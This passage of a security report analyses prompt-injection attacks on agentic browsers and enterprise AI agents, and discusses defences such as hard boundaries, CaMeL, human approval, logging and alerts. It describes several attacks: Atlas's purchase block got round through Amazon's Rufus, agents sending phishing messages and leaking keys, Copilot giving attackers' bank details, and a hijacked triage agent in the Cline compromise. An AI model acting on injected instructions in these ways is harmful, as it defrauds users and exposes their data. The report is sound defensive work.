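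Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, an overview of its August 2026 browser research, lists another bypass of the file block without dating it, so the bypasses may have continued after February. Each bypass was a bug that Perplexity could fix, as Bargury's argument implies. But a filter that lists forbidden address formats will fail whenever the list is missing one. Letting the agent open only ordinary web addresses would be safer, as would running it where the operating system gives it no access to local files.

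### Which browser defences held in August 2026

Agentic browsers are hard to contain because they work across all the sites where the user is logged in. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another, but an agent can read both sites and carry information between them. Researchers outside Zenity have also found this dangerous. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, which reports tests from early 2026, describes cases in which the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies inadequate isolation as the root cause of the attacks its researchers carried out.

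Zenity calls its class of attacks PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command. Its tests covered Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft Edge and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The defence that worked most clearly was in Atlas, which the researchers considered the most hardened browser they had tested. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* reports that a limit in the code stopped the agent from pressing Amazon's final purchase button. The team tried for a couple of days to get past this limit and failed. They then got the order placed by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to do it.

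The block protected the button, but it did not protect the user from an unauthorised purchase. A limit on the payment itself, such as requiring a bank's approval for each new delivery address, would cover both routes. Atlas's soft boundaries did worse. The researchers got past its filter for suspicious pages, its prompt-injection filter, its check on sensitive sites and its instruction to ask before sending messages, and Atlas sent phishing messages to all of the victim's WhatsApp contacts.

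Atlas also ships without access to local files or to services running on the user's computer, and Zenity Labs reports no bypass of either limit. The researchers did bypass the blocks on local services in Gemini and Edge, then used those services to take control of a computer with Gemini and corrupt a database with Edge. Claude's ask-before-acting mode did not stop an attack that stole email and took over accounts.

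These results, all from Zenity, support using hard boundaries. In *PleaseFix*, a summary of a conference talk, Bargury (2026) says that some vendors' deterministic filters and human reviews made his team's work meaningfully harder, though the team found ways past them.

Customers can't wait for complete fixes. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the Atlas and Claude attacks remained unpatched when Zenity published them, months after it had told the vendors. OpenAI acknowledged the risk, and Anthropic classed the reports as "informative". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that administrators can already disable Comet's agent on chosen sites, and that users of the password manager 1Password can turn off automatic sign-in. For research on the open web, a company can also follow Meta's example and give the agent a browser with no logged-in accounts.

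### Measured results for both kinds of defence

Bargury accepts that soft boundaries work most of the time, and vendors' figures suggest these boundaries have improved. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests against an attacker that adapted its methods, attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and new safeguards. Anthropic said this left a meaningful risk. The figure predates the models now in use, so it is a poor guide to exactly how well they resist attacks.

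Low attack success rates can also reflect weak tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of them had reported rates near zero. Real attackers can adapt in the same way. Zenity Labs refined its Comet attack on accounts it controlled until it worked reliably. An attacker who did the same would then need to send the real victim only one invitation, and the victim's security team would never see the failed attempts.

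The best-known attempt to build a hard boundary into an agent's design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of the steps to take. A second model reads untrusted content but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks rules before every action. For example, a document can supply an email address, but it can't add a step that sends an email, and a rule can block sending to an address that came from an untrusted source.

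CaMeL therefore recovers much of what taint analysis offered. It can't track data inside a model either, so it tracks data between the models and the tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with injection attacks, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for an agent with predictable work, though somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. The guarantees don't cover false text, so a planted document could still produce a misleading summary.

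Protecting an agent reduces its performance more when it has to respond to whatever appears on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a follow-up from January 2026, has a model plan every step and alternative before the agent looks at any untrusted content. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of general computer use. An attacker could still manipulate the screen to push the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. These limits favour automating fixed tasks, such as routing invoices, over open-ended browsing with an employee's accounts.

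## Human approval and monitoring of consequential actions

Least privilege still leaves an agent with the powers its job requires. A company can require a person's approval for the riskiest uses of those powers and monitor the agent to catch what the approver doesn't see.

### What Bargury has said about approval

Bargury has published far less about human approval than about hard boundaries. His most relevant piece is mbgsec's *How Should AI Ask for Our Input?* (2025), a blog post about product design, not attackers. In it, he asks what interface an AI system needs when it consults a person, and notes that reviewing work takes different software from creating it. He also welcomed the Agents Rule of Two, which falls back on human approval, and has said that some vendors' human reviews made his team's attacks harder. This suggests that he sees approval as useful, but leaves open which actions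 should need it.

Bargury's advice on monitoring is clearer. According to its notes, his January 2026 interview with Today in Tech offers practical steps to "monitor, contain, and manage AI agent risk". According to the notes for a July 2025 interview, YAAP's *The Call Is Coming From Inside the Agent*, builders should assume that an agent will one day go rogue. The hosts may have written both sets of notes, so the wording may not be his.

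Most of the Black Hat attacks involved no approval step, although Zenity Labs announced in a 2025 press release that they circumvented human oversight. The Copilot Studio replica ran unattended, and SC Media reports that Cursor was in auto-run mode. These attacks show the danger of leaving approval out. Zenity's 2026 research is better evidence that attackers can get around approval, since AgentForger turned off the approval prompts and another attack succeeded despite Claude's ask-before-acting mode.

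PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions* reproduces MITRE ATLAS's entry on this subject. According to the entry, other software may help with the review, but a human makes the final decision. Minor, repetitive tasks may need little oversight, while the most consequential may need several approvers from different organisations. Bargury has contributed to ATLAS, but that isn't enough to attribute this entry's advice to him.

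### Which actions should wait

The most detailed guidance comes from Amazon's cloud business, in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It puts payments, deletions and external messages under the strictest approval. Zenity's attacks are a good reason to add bulk edits and new permissions, which gives five kinds of action:

- Irreversible changes, such as deleting records that have no backup.
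- Payments, including refunds and discounts above a set amount.
- Messages that leave the organisation.
- Bulk edits. Changing one customer's email address is routine, but the Einstein attack changed the addresses of a company's contacts together.
- New permissions, such as an extra connector, a new agent or a change to the approval settings themselves.

AWS lets read-only actions run without approval. That rule would not have caught the attack on ChatGPT and Google Drive, in which ChatGPT only read files but leaked the API keys in them when it displayed an image from an outside web address. A company should therefore treat any request to an outside address as an external message. Nobody can approve every web request by hand, so a list of permitted addresses works better here than a human reviewer.

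Ordinary software should decide which actions are risky. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker's text could cause the model to mark a request as low-risk. Fixed rules can also account for circumstances, such as a refund at 3 a.m. or the tenth refund in an hour.

### What the approver must see

For a payment, the approver needs to see the payee, the account number, the amount, the requester and the source of the account number. The approval software should copy these values from the pending action. If it shows the agent's summary instead, a hijacked agent can describe a transfer to an attacker as a routine refund. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, can pause before an action and pass its name and exact values to the company's own application, which shows them to the user.

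AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning. This can help them catch ordinary mistakes, but if an attacker has hijacked the agent, the reasoning may repeat the attacker's case for the payment. It is safer to show the reasoning below the exact values and label it as the agent's own explanation.

Telling an agent to ask before it acts creates only a soft boundary. Atlas had such an instruction and still sent phishing messages. A hard boundary makes the agent unable to complete the action by itself, for instance because only the approval software holds the login for the payment system. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* gives an expenses example in which ordinary code checks the amount, displays it and stops until a person responds.

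Cloudflare's software can wait months for human approval. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer. If nobody answers, the software normally blocks the request. A short limit is better for payments because the facts may change while a request waits. Any change to the amount or payee after approval should cancel it.

### An illustrative comparison

AWS warns that requiring approval for every action, rather than for a few kinds, produces rubber-stamping. Suppose an accounts agent takes 400 actions a day, of which 20 belong to the five risky kinds, and that eight of every ten attacks need a risky action. All the figures in this example are invented, including the reviewers' success rates.

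| | Approve every action | Approve only risky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 20 |
| Time spent on each | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Total time a day | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Chance of spotting a malicious request | 30% | 90% |
| Attacks stopped out of ten | 3 | About 7 |

Selective approval stops more attacks here, even though it misses two of the ten completely. At these success rates, it will stop more attacks as long as over a third of them need a risky action. If reviewers could spend three careful minutes on each of the 400 daily requests, reviewing every request would stop nine attacks in ten, but it would take 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time employees for one agent.

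How well human approval works depends heavily on how alert the reviewers are. A company can measure this by mixing in harmless test requests that a careful reviewer should refuse and counting how many are approved. Reviewers who approve everything within seconds are probably no longer reading the requests.

AWS also suggests reducing the load by letting a reviewer approve a narrow pattern once, such as sending a weekly report to one named supplier. Later actions that match the pattern go ahead automatically. Approving all future emails in advance would mean that nobody reviews them. Each permission should be easy to revoke.

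### False answers from Copilot and Gemini

Human approval does much less against attacks in which the agent only gives its user false information. Bargury demonstrated one on Microsoft 365 Copilot at Black Hat in August 2024. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, describes how an attacker emails an employee the attacker's own bank details, presented as those of a trusted company. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's bank details, Copilot gives the attacker's, and the employee may send money to the attacker. In a related attack, Copilot directs the employee to a phishing site.

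The answer could look well sourced. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists a version that changed the bank details but kept the references to the original files. In *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, Schwartz (2024) reports Bargury saying that the victim would see no sign of another source. An employee who opened the original file would presumably have found the correct account number, but a genuine reference gives a busy person little reason to check.

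Bargury told Schwartz that his team had found ten security mechanisms inside Copilot, and Microsoft said it was working with him on the flaws. But in August 2025, *Pwn the Enterprise* reported that the 2024 attacks still worked on Copilot and that the same methods worked on Google's Gemini. An outsider could plant the false information by email or calendar invitation. Bargury listed the reports to both companies as closed after more than 90 days, but didn't list either problem as fixed.

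Neither assistant would have shown an approval prompt, because neither made the payment. A second signature would help only if the second signer checked the account number against another source. A colleague who relies on the first employee's note, or asks the same assistant, may approve the same wrong number.

The approver therefore needs a source that the agent can't influence. For payments, this can be a supplier record that staff have already verified and no agent can edit. Payment software can check account numbers against that record and hold any payment that doesn't match. Someone then phones the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the email or the assistant. Passkeys help against phishing links because this kind of login works only on the genuine website.

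The approver sometimes has to be someone other than the user, because an attacker who has taken over an employee's account can approve whatever the agent proposes. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports a demonstration by the security company Barracuda in which an attacker used Copilot from a compromised account to speed up email fraud. Sending the approval request to a manager's phone would at least force the attacker to deceive or compromise someone else.

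### "When your AI systems are targeted, will you know?"

Bargury wrote in the January 2026 edition of the mbgsec newsletter that he spent 2025 asking security teams this question. He said the answer was almost always no, and that some people added that the threats existed only in the imagination of researchers like him.

In mbgsec's *First Public Confirmation of Threat Actors Targeting AI Systems* (2026), Bargury discussed how researchers who run decoy servers had seen someone searching the internet for ways to use other people's AI models. GreyNoise, a company that tracks such scanning, recorded 80,469 sessions from two internet addresses in 11 days. Both addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit known software flaws, so Bargury concluded that the operator was probably a criminal looking for money.

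This was scanning, and the post reports no break-in. The operator seemed to want free access to commercial models, which is less serious than taking over an agent that can read company data. The word "first" is also debatable, because in July 2025 Bargury had already investigated how a hacker put a malicious prompt into a release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q.

Bargury argued that any company with an exposed AI system and no alert now knew its monitoring had missed the scan. That overstates the case a little, because two scanners may not have reached every exposed system. But the scan averaged about 300 sessions an hour, which should trigger even a simple alarm on traffic volume. Prompt injection is much harder to detect because it may take only one email. Bargury told Schwartz in 2024 that Microsoft's monitoring tools might detect repeated attempts but would miss an attack this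 precise.

### The Cline compromise

A real attack through prompt injection followed within weeks. Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, used an agent based on Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on its public GitHub page. Bargury reconstructed the attack in mbgsec's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026):

- 1 January: the researcher Adnan Khan privately warned Cline that a bug report could hijack the agent. Cline didn't respond to this or to three later messages.
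- 28 January: an attacker who had apparently found Khan's public tests filed a malicious report. The agent followed it, and the attacker obtained the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.
- 9 February: Khan published the flaw, and Cline fixed it about 30 minutes later.
- 17 February: the attacker used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours.

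Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter proving a point, but someone with the same access could have delivered malware.

Cline had 27 days' warning before the attack and a further 20 days between the theft and the altered release. A stolen credential still worked eight days after the flaw was fixed. Better monitoring of the agent might have caught it installing a stranger's software when its job was to sort bug reports. Human approval could also have stopped the release, but only at the service that distributes the software, because the attacker no longer needed Cline's agent by then.

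The investigation shows why a company should keep logs where an attacker can't delete them. The malicious bug report had disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered it from an independent public archive, but he couldn't recover the attacker's scripts.

### Records, alerts and the off switch

For every run, a company should record what started the agent, the content it read and its source, each action with its exact values, and the identity the agent used. AWS adds the name of each approver, the decision, and the times of the request and response. The YAAP notes also mention reasoning traces, the model's written account of its steps. These can help explain a failure, but the log of actions is better evidence of what happened. Bargury's reading list for an October 2025 talk, mbgsec's *Make Real Progress In Security From AI* (2025), includes OWASP's Agent Observability Standard.

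The demonstrated attacks suggest specific alerts:

| Attack | What to record | When to alert |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Google Drive | Files read and web addresses contacted | The agent contacts a new address just after reading an outsider's file |
| Copilot Studio replica | Recipients and contents of emails | Customer records go to an outside address |
| AgentForger | New agents and changes to settings | Someone creates an agent with approvals off |
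| Copilot and Gemini | Account numbers on payments | The number differs from the supplier's record |
| Cline | Commands run and credentials used | The agent installs software, or a release skips the usual process |

Companies can't always get these records from a vendor. According to Schwartz, Bargury warned in 2024 that attackers could take data out through Copilot without producing logs. A buyer should run a test task before deployment and check that every step appears in the logs.

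When an alert looks serious, the team should first stop the agent's timers and triggers, then revoke its credentials, and save the logs before deleting anything. The Cline case shows that it is also essential to replace every password and key the agent could read. Before restarting the agent, the team should check for planted memories, altered settings and any new agents it created. A rehearsal will show whether the person on call has the authority to do all this at night.

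Zenity sells this kind of monitoring, and investors backed it in August to secure agents while they run, according to Dina's *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models* (2026). Intellyx's *Zenity* (2026) reports that the product works in line with the agent, so customers can do more than receive alerts. That matters when a theft takes seconds. But these features aren't evidence of how many attacks the product catches. At Black Hat in August 2026, Zenity's Ben Hanson said of the wider problem, "We don't know how to govern agency," according to SC Media's *Black Hat*.

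A buyer can get independent evidence by having an outside team attack a test copy of its own agents, without telling the vendor when. The buyer should count the attacks the product stops, the time to each alert and the false alarms. With 100 agents like the one in the accounts example, a monitor that wrongly flags one action in a thousand would raise 40 false alarms a day.
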